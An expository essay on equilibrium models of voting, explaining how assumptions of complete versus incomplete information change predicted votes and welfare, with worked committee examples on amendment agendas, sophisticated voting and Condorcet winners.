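# Complete and Incomplete Information in Equilibrium Models of Voting, from Committees to Large Electorates

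## What a voting model assumes that voters know

A game-theoretic model of voting treats voters as players in a game. Each voter has preferences over the possible results, and a rule such as majority rule turns their votes into a result. Economists and political scientists use these models to predict how people vote when they care about the result and think about how others will vote, and to judge how well a voting rule serves the voters. The same framework applies to a committee of three and to a national electorate.

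The best vote often depends on what other people will do, so a voting model must specify what each voter knows about the others. Under complete information, every voter's preferences, the rules and the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Under incomplete information, at least some voters don't know others' preferences, costs or evidence, and instead have beliefs about them. The two assumptions lead to the same votes in some voting problems, but in others they lead to different winners, different turnout and opposite conclusions about whether the voting rule works well.

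### Three voters and two options

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo choose between options A and B by majority vote, and nobody may abstain. All three prefer A, and this is common knowledge. Each gets a payoff of 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, regardless of how they vote.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no voter gains by changing only their own. Three votes for A form an equilibrium, and so do three votes for B. Ana dislikes B, but if she alone switches to A, B still wins by two votes to one, and the same is true for Ben and Cleo. None of them is pivotal, meaning that none can change the outcome by changing only their own vote. Of the eight ways the three can vote, five are equilibria: the unanimous vote for A, the three two-to-one wins for A, and the unanimous vote for B. The two-to-one wins for B are not equilibria, because either B voter could switch and make A win.

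This problem gets worse in larger groups. Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides on applied game theory, points out that any winning margin of three or more gives an equilibrium, whatever the voters want, because no single voter can overturn it. With 101 voters and two options, about 84 per cent of the possible ways to cast the votes have a margin that large, so the theory predicts very little.

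The usual remedy is to exclude weakly dominated strategies. One action weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. If Ben and Cleo vote the same way, Ana's vote makes no difference. If they split, her vote decides the outcome, and she does better by voting for A. So a vote for A weakly dominates a vote for B, and the unanimous vote for B is excluded. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, proves more generally that with two options and costless voting, a vote for one's favourite weakly dominates both a vote for the other option and abstention. Exactly one pattern of voting then remains, in which everyone who is not indifferent votes for their favourite.

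The restriction is more than a convenience. Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone votes as intended, so a voter who backs an option she dislikes runs no risk, but she does run one if others can make mistakes. If Ben and Cleo both mean to vote for B but each marks A by mistake one time in a hundred, they split about 2 per cent of the time, and Ana then regrets having voted for B with them.

Excluding weakly dominated strategies is much less effective with three options, and leaves many equilibria. Consider a voter who ranks A above B and B above C, in an election where the option with the most votes wins. A vote for C is weakly dominated, but a vote for B is not. In an example from Osborne's slides, the other voters cast 15 votes for A, 30 for B and 31 for C. One more vote for A leaves C the winner, while one more for B produces a tie between B and C. A sincere vote is a vote for the option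 one prefers among those on the ballot, and a strategic vote departs from it to get a better final outcome. The voter in this example has good reason to vote strategically, but only because she knows the other totals. Choosing among the remaining equilibria therefore requires asking what voters believe about each other.

### Types and beliefs

Complete information was the natural starting point for the theory of committees, because committee members meet often and talk. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, explicitly assumes that every member knows the preference schedules of all the others. The strategic analysis of voting goes back to Robin Farquharson, who published his equilibrium concept in a French journal in 1955, according to Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. In 1961 Farquharson and the philosopher Michael Dummett conjectured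 that probably no voting procedure makes a sincere vote the best one in every situation. Farquharson (1969), in *Theory of voting*, needed only each voter's ranking of the options, not the strength of their preferences. The book's best-known idea is sophisticated voting, which under complete information means reasoning backwards from the last vote in a known sequence to the first.

The other tradition began outside the study of voting. According to Econlib, John Nash's work in the early 1950s dealt with players who know each other's preferences, and John Harsanyi asked what happens when they do not. Harsanyi (1967) explains in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that this leads to a regress of expectations. If Ana does not know what Ben wants, her choice depends on what she expects his preferences to be, on what she thinks he expects hers to be, on what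 she thinks he thinks she expects, and so on indefinitely.

Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding a lottery at the start of the game, in which nature draws a type for each player. A voter's type is what that voter privately knows, such as a preference ranking, a voting cost or a piece of evidence. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the lottery's probabilities. Those probabilities and a player's own type determine what the player believes about everyone else, including what the others believe, so the modeler doesn't have to specify the endless chain of expectations step by step. In Harsanyi's terms, the new game has complete but imperfect information, because its rules are common knowledge but players don't observe some of nature's moves. Writers on voting still call it a game of incomplete information.

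A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game. Each type maximises expected payoff given beliefs about the other voters' types. A strategy therefore lists an action for every type a voter might have had. Ana knows her own type, but her strategy must cover the other types too because Ben does not know which type she is. To work out his own best vote, he needs to consider what each possible Ana would do.

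Now suppose that each of the three voters favours A with probability 0.52 and B with probability 0.48, independently of the others. If everyone votes for their favourite, the chance that the other two split, leaving Ana pivotal, is 2 × 0.52 × 0.48, or just under one half. In that event she wants to have voted for her own favourite, and otherwise her vote does not matter, so sincere voting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With two options, sincere voting is also an ex-post equilibrium, a stronger condition under which no voter would regret their strategy after learning everyone's type, so beliefs do not matter. The votes and the winner are therefore the same under complete and incomplete information. This agreement may not hold once there is a third option, a series of votes, a cost of voting, or evidence scattered among the voters.

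Uncertainty alone does not rule out multiple equilibria. If all three vote for B whatever their type, nobody is ever pivotal, so this is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Excluding weakly dominated strategies is still necessary, as it was when preferences were common knowledge.

Harsanyi's construction, in its standard form, also restricts what players can believe. All players start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have learned different things. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 13*, point out that it therefore cannot be common knowledge between two players that they assign different probabilities to the same event. Such a model fits badly when supporters of two rival candidates openly disagree about who is likely to win. Harsanyi extended the theory to beliefs without a common starting point, but most applications still assume one.

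### Why common knowledge is a strong assumption

Everybody can know something without it being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that only she knows. When one student announces it aloud, each learns that the others know, and that the others know that she knows, though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

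Whether the further layers matter depends on the game. Osborne and Rubinstein describe two players who gain only if both attack and conditions are good, which happens half the time. Only one player observes the conditions. If they are good, that player's machine sends a message to the other's, and the machines keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Even if each message is very unlikely to get lost, neither player ever attacks in the only equilibrium when a failed attack loses more than a successful one gains. The player who observes bad conditions doesn't attack. If the other player receives no message, they think bad conditions are likely and don't attack either. A player whose machine has sent one or more messages thinks it slightly more likely than not that the last one never arrived. In that case, the previous steps show that the partner won't attack, so attacking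 would lose on average. The same reasoning applies in turn to every number of messages. Voters who must settle on one of two acceptable candidates to defeat a third face a somewhat similar coordination problem.

Van Ditmarsch, Lang and Saffidine (2013), in *Strategic voting and the logic of knowledge*, note that social choice theory typically assumes common knowledge of preferences, and set out a logic that does not require this assumption. Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018), in *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?*, build cases that have the same true preferences but different equilibria, because the voters know different things about one another. They also show that if voters know only their own rankings and consider every combination of the others' rankings possible, then in a large enough election won by the option with the most votes, no voter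 can know that a strategic vote would help, because everyone else might share that voter's ranking and elect the same favourite anyway. A voter with incomplete information therefore needs some idea of the probabilities to judge whether a strategic vote is worth the risk.

### Three levels of knowledge

Where the odds come from is a question that the phrase "incomplete information" tends to blur. Three situations are worth keeping apart.

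When preferences are known, each voter knows how every other voter ranks the alternatives, for example that Ben wants A and Cleo wants B. This is complete information about preferences. When only the distribution of preferences is known, the other voters don't know what Ben wants, but they know the probability that a voter like him favours A. When the distribution is unknown, voters are unsure of that probability too. This creates aggregate uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the overall split of opinion that remains however large the electorate is.

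A model can assume that voters know some things and are uncertain about others. In one of Osborne's models of costly voting, everyone knows how many people favour each option and is uncertain only about what it costs the others to vote. Osborne concedes that assuming voters know these numbers is unreasonable for many elections, but does so to limit the uncertainty to one source.

In a small committee, a known distribution leaves a great deal open. In a large electorate it leaves almost nothing open about the result. Suppose that each of *n* voters favours A with probability *p*, independently of the others. The share who favour A then has mean *p* and standard deviation

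$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With *p* = 0.52 and a million voters, the standard deviation of A's vote share is √0.2496 / 1,000, or about 0.0005 (0.05 percentage points). A's expected share is 2 percentage points above one half, or forty standard deviations. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the group grows if everyone votes for their favourite.

| Number of voters | Standard deviation of A's share (percentage points) | Chance that B wins |
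|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.8 | 47% |
| 101 | 5.0 | 34% |
| 10,001 | 0.5 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | less than 1 in 10³⁴⁹ |

If a model assumes that a million voters have independent preferences drawn from a known distribution, the voters can almost certainly predict the winner, even though they do not know their neighbours' preferences. A vote still matters only in a tie or near-tie, so a voter who acts on that possibility has to work out which of several extremely unlikely ties is the most likely.

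This result depends heavily on the assumptions that votes are independent and that *p* is known exactly. If everyone instead regards each value of *p* between 0.48 and 0.56 as equally likely, the average is still 0.52, but B wins whenever *p* is below one half, which is a quarter of the range. B's chance of winning is therefore about 25 per cent, whether there are a million voters or a hundred million. With a million voters, the standard deviation of A's share is now 2.3 percentage points, about 46 times what it was. An exact tie is also much more likely. A's total is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 80,000 votes, so the probability of a tie is about 1 in 80,000, compared with less than 1 in 10³⁵⁰ when *p* is known to be 0.52.

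Harsanyi's framework can include this case if nature first draws *p* and then uses it to draw each voter's preference. A voter's own preference is then weak evidence about everyone else's, and conversations or polls may provide evidence too. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, uses this approach for elections in which a majority must unite behind one of two challengers, and has voters infer each challenger's support from private signals. The term "incomplete information" covers models in which voters know *p* and models in which they don't, although the difference affects how far voters coordinate. Osborne (2025) finds in *Voting with many alternatives* that whether such a majority succeeds in a large population depends on the precise nature of the uncertainty.

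### Uncertainty about preferences and about facts

So far, voters have had private values, meaning that each voter knows which option suits them and is uncertain only about the other voters. If Ana learns Ben's type, she may vote differently because she knows more about the likely result, but she will still want the same result.

With common values, a voter's best option depends on facts that other voters have evidence about. *Aggregating Information by Voting* traces the basic case to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 about an electorate whose members share an objective but disagree about which of two policies is more likely to achieve it. Each member's opinion is a private signal of the truth. For example, a juror who learns what another juror noticed may want a different verdict.

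In Osborne and Rubinstein's three-person version, a patient needs one of two treatments, each equally likely to be right. Three experts examine the patient independently, each reaches the correct conclusion with probability *q*, greater than one half, and a majority of their recommendations decides. It is common knowledge that the experts have identical aims, but none of them knows what the others found. If all three recommend what they concluded, the patient gets the right treatment with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which is 78.4 per cent when *q* is 0.7. This is an equilibrium, but so is all three recommending the same treatment regardless of what they found, which is right half the time. In a third equilibrium, one expert always recommends one treatment, another always recommends the other, and the third decides the outcome, which is right with probability *q*, or 70 per cent in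 this example. Shared aims therefore do not guarantee that the group makes good use of what its members know.

### Measures of welfare

To say that one information assumption leads to a better result than another, one needs a standard, and the literature uses several.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Finding it requires only each voter's ranking of the options. It may not exist. If one voter ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When nature draws the voters' types, the Condorcet winner can also change from one draw to the next, so it is natural to ask how often the voting rule selects it.

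Utilitarian welfare is the sum of all voters' payoffs, so it reflects how much they care about the outcome. It can disagree with the Condorcet standard with as few as three voters. Suppose Ana and Ben each get a payoff of 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, while Cleo gets 0 if A wins and 5 if B wins. A is the Condorcet winner, by two votes to one. But the payoffs sum to 2 under A and 5 under B, so the majority's choice is wrong by the utilitarian standard. When types are uncertain, economists usually take the expected value of this sum over all possible types.

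Summing payoffs requires stronger assumptions about them than predicting behaviour does. Cleo votes for B whether it is worth 5 or 0.5 to her, but at 0.5 the total payoff under B falls below the total under A, which reverses the utilitarian verdict. The sum is meaningful only if one person's payoffs are comparable with another's, and observing how Cleo votes in this game cannot establish that they are.

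When voting is costly, utilitarian welfare is the sum of payoffs minus the voting costs. Suppose Cleo's payoff is still 5 and each vote costs the voter 0.4. If all three vote, A wins and net welfare is 2 − 1.2, or 0.8. If only Ana votes, A still wins and net welfare is 1.6. A comparison based only on who wins would rate the two cases equally, so it can matter a great deal whether a welfare result counts voting costs.

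When voters have common values, the standard for judging an election is the outcome they would choose if they pooled all their evidence. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga ask when voting in large elections can achieve this outcome even though the evidence is scattered among the voters. This standard is less strict than requiring the correct decision. If two of the three experts conclude that the first treatment is right and the third disagrees, the pooled evidence favours the first treatment, and a committee that selects it has done as well as it could. With *q* at 0.7, the committee will still be wrong in 30 per cent of such cases.

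## An amendment vote in a three-member committee

When Ana, Ben and Cleo had only two options, they voted the same way whether or not they knew each other's preferences. With a third option and a second vote, that knowledge can change how they vote. Suppose they must choose a low, medium or high budget, labelled options 1, 2 and 3. They use an amendment procedure, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option until only one is left. They vote first on 1 against 2, and then on the winner against 3. A simple majority decides each vote, and nobody abstains.

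Kleiner and Moldovanu (2017) analyse this committee in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*. They assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite option on the scale and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. This excludes the two of the six possible rankings that put the middle option last, leaving 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1, each listed from best to worst.

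With an odd number of members, single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner, which is the favourite of the middle member when members are ordered by their favourites. The middle member and everyone further right prefer this alternative to anything on its left, and they form a majority. The same holds in the other direction.

### Reasoning backwards from the last vote

In the complete-information case, all three members know that Ana ranks the options 1-2-3, Ben 2-3-1 and Cleo 3-2-1. Option 2 is the Condorcet winner because Ana and Ben prefer it to 3, and Ben and Cleo prefer it to 1.

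If everyone votes sincerely, option 2 beats 1 with the votes of Ben and Cleo, and then beats 3 with the votes of Ana and Ben. Sincere voting is not an equilibrium, however, because Cleo can do better by voting for option 1, her least favourite, in the first vote. Option 1 then wins by two to one, and in the second vote she and Ben vote for option 3 over 1, which gives her the high budget.

Sophisticated voting, Farquharson's method of working back from the last vote, takes this into account. Only two options remain in the last vote, so voting for the one you prefer is weakly dominant. Everyone can foresee that 3 would beat 1 and that 2 would beat 3, so the first vote, nominally between 1 and 2, is in effect between 3 and 2. Cleo votes for 1 because it leads to 3. Ana votes against 1, her favourite, because it would lose to 3, the high budget. Ben votes for 2, which wins by two to one and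 then beats 3. Ana and Cleo vote strategically, but the outcome is the same as if everyone had voted sincerely.

This holds for any sequence of two-way majority votes in which every option has some path to victory. If the last vote includes the Condorcet winner, that option wins by definition. At the vote before that, at least one of the two choices leads to the Condorcet winner. If the other leads to a different option, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner and votes for the choice that leads to it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote. Changing the order of the votes can therefore change which members vote strategically, but not which option wins.

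According to Horan's *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, Farquharson analyzed no more than three options. Kleiner and Moldovanu credit the general result to Nicholas Miller's 1977 work, and McKelvey and Niemi set out sophisticated voting as a multi-stage game the following year. The result requires a Condorcet winner. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, sophisticated voters choose B when the first vote is A against B, but A when the first vote is A against C.

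### The same committee with private preferences

Now suppose each member knows only their own ranking. Kleiner and Moldovanu label the four rankings 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1 as types *t*₁ to *t*₄, respectively. Nature draws each member's type independently, with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₄ that everyone knows. Every member gets a payoff of 1 from their favourite option, *v* from their second choice and 0 from their last, with *v* between 0 and 1. The payoffs now matter because members must choose between gambles.

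Kleiner and Moldovanu show that the following strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Everyone votes sincerely in the second vote. In the first, types *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ vote sincerely, while *t*₄, whose favourite is option 3, votes for option 1. The equilibrium exists if

$$v \le \frac{\min(q_2,q_3)}{q_2+q_3}.$$

To check it, consider a member who is pivotal in the first vote. One colleague, a *t*₁ or a *t*₄, must have voted for option 1, and the other, a *t*₂ or a *t*₃, for option 2.

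Types *t*₂ and *t*₃ have the easiest decision. A pivotal member of either type knows that one colleague also ranks option 2 first. If option 2 survives the first vote, the two of them will elect it in the second, so voting sincerely secures their favourite.

Suppose Cleo is a *t*₄. If the colleague voting for option 1 is another *t*₄, Cleo's first vote doesn't matter, because the two of them will elect option 3 in the second. If that colleague is a *t*₁, a sincere vote for option 2 guarantees option 2, which is worth *v* to her. A vote for option 1 instead leads to a contest between 1 and 3, decided by the member whose favourite is option 2. That member prefers option 3, Cleo's favourite, with probability *q*₃/(*q*₂ + *q*₃), so voting for option 1 is worthwhile for her if *v* is no greater than that probability.

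Ana, a *t*₁, votes for option 1 even though she knows that *t*₄ members are voting for it in order to defeat it later. If she helps option 2 through, it wins the later vote and she gets *v*. If she helps option 1 through, it wins the later vote unless her colleagues are a *t*₄ and a *t*₃. The chance that option 1 wins is at least *q*₂/(*q*₂ + *q*₃), so the condition on *v* is more than enough to keep her voting for it.

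If all four types are equally likely, the condition requires *v* to be at most 0.5. The table gives each type's expected payoff from its first vote when it is pivotal and *v* is 0.4.

| Type | Ranking | Votes for 1 | Votes for 2 | Equilibrium vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | 1-2-3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| *t*₂ | 2-1-3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2 |
| *t*₃ | 2-3-1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2 |
| *t*₄ | 3-2-1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1 |

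The Condorcet winner loses if and only if the three members have three different favourites. Option 2 is then the Condorcet winner, but the members who favour options 1 and 3 both vote for option 1, which eliminates option 2. Each member's favourite is option 1 with probability 1/4, option 2 with probability 1/2 and option 3 with probability 1/4. Three different favourites can be assigned to the three members in six ways, so the Condorcet winner loses with probability 6 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 18.75 per cent.

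Option 2 would have given the members payoffs of 0.4, 1 and 0.4, for a total of 1.8. Instead, an option at one end of the scale wins, and the payoffs are 1, 0.4 and 0, for a total of 1.4. Averaged over all draws, total utility falls from about 2.31 to 2.23. The loss is modest because the committee chooses wrongly in fewer than one draw in five, though those draws are more than a quarter of the ones in which option 2 is the Condorcet winner.

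Complete information would have prevented the loss in each of these draws by revealing Ben's ranking to Cleo and Ana. If Ben's second choice is option 1, Cleo's gamble will fail, and she would not try it if she knew his ranking. If his second choice is option 3, the gamble will succeed unless Ana blocks it by voting for option 2, which she would do if she knew his ranking.

Private preferences do not always have this effect. If *v* is above *q*₃/(*q*₂ + *q*₃), Cleo prefers a sure compromise to the gamble. Sincere voting by everyone is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner always wins. With equal type probabilities, raising *v* from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to produce this result. Even with the same rules and possible rankings, whether a committee reliably chooses the Condorcet winner can therefore depend on how much members at one end of the scale value the middle option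 and which way they expect those in the middle to lean.

### A favourite that loses, longer agendas and straw polls

Before Kleiner and Moldovanu, Ordeshook and Palfrey (1988) showed in *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* that a Condorcet winner can lose when preferences are private. They applied Bayesian equilibrium to amendment votes when nearly all the literature assumed complete information. They derived three results, each showing that a property that holds under complete information can fail without it.

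A Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee ranks it first. To see how, suppose three members vote on A against B and then on the winner against C. Each member's ranking is equally likely to be A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. A second choice is worth 0.6.

In one equilibrium, members who rank A first vote for B in the first vote, and everyone else votes sincerely. Suppose an A-B-C member is pivotal. One colleague has voted for A. Only C-A-B members do that in this equilibrium, so this colleague will support C in the final vote. The other colleague is equally likely to rank A first or B first. A would beat C only if that colleague ranks A first, so a vote for A is worth 0.5. B would certainly beat C, so a vote for B is worth 0.6.

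Every A-B-C member reasons this way, even when all three members have that ranking. In that case they vote unanimously for B, which then beats C, although they would have learned from a show of hands that they all wanted A. Option A never wins in this equilibrium, because it can win the first vote only if two C-A-B members vote for it, and those two then elect C.

Ordeshook and Palfrey's second result concerns the agenda-setter's power. Under complete information, any outcome reachable through a long amendment agenda is also reachable in two votes (the "two-step theorem"). Osborne gives a version in which the agenda-setter must include a fixed status quo in the first vote. Suppose the agenda-setter wants option *x*, which loses to the status quo in a direct vote. If *x* beats some option *z*, and *z* beats the status quo, the agenda-setter can hold a first vote between the status quo and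 *x*, with the winner to meet *z*. Sophisticated members see that the status quo would lose to *z* and that *x* would beat *z*. They therefore treat the first vote as a choice between *z* and *x*, and *x* wins.

Further rounds of voting would not let the agenda-setter obtain any additional outcomes. If no such *z* exists, the status quo beats both *x* and everything that *x* beats. Any agenda that let *x* win would then let the status quo win instead.

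The two-vote plan works because everyone can foresee which option would win each final vote. When preferences are private, each choice in the first vote may lead to an uncertain outcome, and Ordeshook and Palfrey show that the theorem can fail. Even when preferences are known, the theorem applies only to amendment agendas. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) found that common parliamentary practice allows other kinds of agenda, which give the agenda-setter more influence even when members vote strategically.

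The third result is that a non-binding vote, such as a straw poll, can change the final outcome. Under complete information, members learn nothing new about preferences from a straw poll. In the example with A, B and C, an honest straw poll could show three A-B-C members that they agree, and they could then elect A. But members may not answer honestly. In the budget committee, Cleo's gamble depends on Ana not knowing which way Ben leans, so Cleo has a reason to keep everyone's preferences hidden. Binding votes can also reveal information when there are several rounds, because an early vote may influence what colleagues believe and how they vote later. With three options this doesn't matter, since everyone votes sincerely in the second and final vote whatever they have learned.

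Lehtinen (2007), in *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas*, objects to the assumptions behind the first of these results. Three options allow six strict rankings, but Ordeshook and Palfrey's members know that only three of them can occur. Lehtinen argues that it is odd to assume members do not know each other's preferences but can rule out half the possible rankings with certainty. Without this restriction, members who consider all six rankings equally likely and have no other information give each option an even chance of winning any possible final contest, and in Lehtinen's model they all vote sincerely.

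The objection is weaker against Kleiner and Moldovanu's example. They exclude only the two rankings that make no sense on a left-right scale, and a committee setting a budget may well know that nobody ranks the medium figure last. Lehtinen also accepts that a Condorcet winner can lose and constructs a case in which one does, although the option chosen instead has a higher total utility because of how strongly the members feel.

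Lehtinen also criticises the way these models use pivotality. He accepts that voters should choose as if their vote might matter, but considers it irrational for them to revise their beliefs about colleagues on the assumption that it does. In the budget committee, both methods lead to the same votes. If Cleo uses only the original probabilities, option 3 beats 1 three-quarters of the time, so a vote for option 1 is worth 0.75 to her. A vote for option 2 is worth about 0.66, so she still votes for option 1, and the other types also vote as before.

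### Voting on the extremes first

The committee can avoid the problem by changing the order of the votes. Suppose the members vote first on option 1 against option 3, and then on the winner against option 2. Sincere voters of types *t*₁ and *t*₂ choose option 1 in the first vote, while *t*₃ and *t*₄ choose option 3.

Ana, whose favourite is option 1, has no reason to vote for option 3. If option 1 goes through, the final result will be 1 or 2, and if option 3 goes through, it will be 2 or 3. For her, either result in the first case is at least as good as any in the second. Similarly, Cleo, whose favourite is option 3, has no reason to vote for option 1.

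Ben prefers option 2, which is not in the first vote. Suppose his second choice is option 1. His vote matters only if one colleague has voted for 1 and the other for 3. The colleague who voted for 3 must prefer 2 to 1, as every single-peaked voter on that side of the scale does. If Ben votes sincerely for 1, he can be sure that he and this colleague will elect option 2 in the next vote. The same argument holds with options 1 and 3 swapped if his second choice is option 3.

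None of this depends on *v*, on the probabilities, or on what members learn between the votes. Sincere voting is an ex-post equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner always wins. In the draws with three different favourites, total utility is again 1.8. The committee reaches the same result as under complete information, although no member learns the others' preferences before voting. Members need to know only the agenda and their own preferences to follow this strategy, as Osborne points out for a related class of agendas.

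Kleiner and Moldovanu prove that the same approach works with any number of options if the procedure meets two conditions. The first, which they call convexity, requires that the options still possible after each choice in a vote have no gaps on the left-right scale. If the first vote is 1 against 2, a win for 1 leaves options 1 and 3, with a gap where option 2 was. Cleo's gamble uses this gap, which lets her remove the middle option and keep her favourite. If the first vote is 1 against 3, the remaining options are either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, and neither set has a gap.

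In a longer amendment procedure, convexity means that each vote is between the two most extreme remaining options. A committee can also use a successive procedure, in which it votes on options one at a time and stops when it accepts one. This procedure is convex if each option the committee votes on lies at one end of those remaining.

The second condition, monotonicity, requires roughly that a more extreme option need at least as many votes to pass as a more moderate one on the same side. Using a simple majority for every vote always satisfies it. Suppose instead that the committee uses a successive procedure in which option 1 needs two votes to pass, option 2 is considered next and needs all three, and option 3 is the result if both are rejected. Ben's ranking is 2-1-3, Ana's favourite is 1 and Cleo's is 3. If Ben votes sincerely and joins Cleo in rejecting option 1, Cleo can then block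 option 2 alone. Ben ends up with his last choice, whereas accepting option 1 would have given him his second.

If the requirements are reversed, so that option 1 needs all three votes and option 2 needs two, Ben can be pivotal in the first vote only if both colleagues support option 1. In that case, both must prefer option 2 to option 3, so he can safely reject option 1 and wait for option 2.

The general proof extends Ben's reasoning. It is simplest when each vote splits the remaining options into a left block and a right block. Take a member whose favourite is in the left block, and let *k* be the rightmost option in that block. Because her preferences are single-peaked, she prefers *k* to everything in the right block. If she is pivotal, the number of colleagues with favourites at *k* or further left is exactly one short of what the left block needs to win. Later votes may include proposals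 to move further left than *k*. By convexity, no more colleagues will support such a move than supported the left block, and by monotonicity the move needs at least as many votes as the left block did. It therefore fails unless she supports it. By voting for the left block now, she can secure an outcome she likes at least as much as *k*, so voting for the right block cannot be better.

Kleiner and Moldovanu's full theorem also covers amendment procedures, where the same option can survive whichever way a vote goes. Their proof shows that no group of members can gain by jointly departing from sincere voting, at least if the group does not randomise. This matters in legislatures where parties vote as blocs. The Condorcet result requires a simple majority at every stage. With higher thresholds that still satisfy monotonicity, sincere voting remains an equilibrium, but the committee may choose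 an option away from the median. A committee could, for example, use such thresholds to make large budgets harder to adopt without giving anyone a reason to vote strategically.

### What the guarantee requires

Even when the first vote is between the two extremes, the guarantee depends on single-peaked preferences. Suppose Ana prefers either extreme to a compromise and ranks the options 1-3-2, while Ben ranks them 2-1-3 and Cleo 3-2-1. If all three vote sincerely, option 1 beats 3 with the votes of Ana and Ben, then loses to 2, Ana's last choice. If Ana had voted for 3 in the first vote, 3 would have won and then beaten 2, so she regrets voting sincerely. The committee also has no Condorcet winner, since majorities prefer 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The guarantee holds "whatever members believe" only if they take it for granted that their colleagues' preferences are single-peaked too.

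Kleiner and Moldovanu's *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees* extends the approach from options on a line to options connected like the branches of a tree, such as several reforms that each lead away from the status quo. Each vote divides the remaining tree into two smaller ones, and strategic voting again coincides with sincere voting.

Someone must still decide which options are extreme. Kleiner and Moldovanu acknowledge that people can interpret proposals differently, which allows manipulation that a fixed procedural order would prevent. As with two options, there are also equilibria in which everyone votes the same way regardless of preferences. To exclude them, Kleiner and Moldovanu consider only strategies in which, at every vote, a member would vote one way under some possible preferences and the other way under others. All equilibria in such strategies produce the same winner.

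Sincere voting is also not a dominant strategy, because it is the best response to colleagues who vote sincerely but not to every pattern of votes. Suppose the committee uses a successive procedure with simple majorities, and Ben's ranking is 2-1-3. One colleague accepts option 1 in the first vote but would choose 3 over 2 in the second, which no sincere single-peaked voter would do. The other rejects both 1 and 2. Ben's sincere vote is to reject option 1, but that leads to option 3, so he does better to accept option 1.

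The guarantee also depends on private values. In *Voting with interdependent values*, Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023) study committees in which a member's ideal policy depends partly on evidence that colleagues hold, as on the board of a central bank when economic shocks in one region affect the others. In their model, each member receives a signal, and her ideal point is a weighted average of that signal and the mean of the other members' signals. Suppose signals are either −1 or +1 and a member puts a weight of 0.6 on her own. If she receives +1, her ideal point is +1 when both colleagues also receive +1, but 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when both receive −1. She therefore cannot tell which policy she prefers from her own signal alone.

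Two procedures that give the same result under private values can now give different results. With two possible signals, an amendment procedure still elects the option that would be the Condorcet winner if everyone knew all the signals, provided that it pairs the most extreme remaining options and members see the tally after each vote. The tallies let members learn about colleagues on both sides of the scale. A successive procedure can fail to elect that option even when it takes the extremes first, because members learn in only one direction. With more than two possible signals, members can exaggerate their evidence, and Gershkov and colleagues show that no voting procedure can guarantee that this option wins, even in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

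## Do legislators know one another's preferences?

The Condorcet winner could lose in the budget committee only because the members did not know each other's rankings. Whether this can happen in a real legislature depends on what its members know about each other's preferences, and one can reasonably argue that they know enough for the complete-information assumption to fit.

### The case for the assumption, and its weak points

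A legislative chamber has a few hundred members and a committee perhaps twenty, so members can learn about their colleagues one at a time, as voters in a national election cannot. But the few members in the middle decide a close vote, and their preferences are often the hardest to predict. This is true even of the US Supreme Court, whose nine judges vote first on whether to hear a case and then on how to decide it. Kleiner and Moldovanu argue that the main uncertainty there comes from moderate judges, whose ideology is a poor guide to their votes.

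Members also meet repeatedly and talk. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, rely on this when they assume that members of the US Congress know each other's preferences. They expect party leaders, senior colleagues and social networks to pass on what some members know and others don't. But this works only if members tell the truth. A member planning a gamble like Cleo's has good reason to misstate her ranking, and one whose vote is in doubt may be able to bargain for a favour. Colleagues can punish a lie they detect, but a vote between two options never reveals a full ranking, so many lies go undetected.

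Public voting records are harder to fake, but they can mislead about preferences if legislators voted strategically, and a new issue has no record. In 2008 the German parliament voted on how many stem cell lines to allow in research. Cross-party groups drafted the proposals, and the parties formally released their members from discipline. Kleiner and Moldovanu report considerable uncertainty about the outcome.

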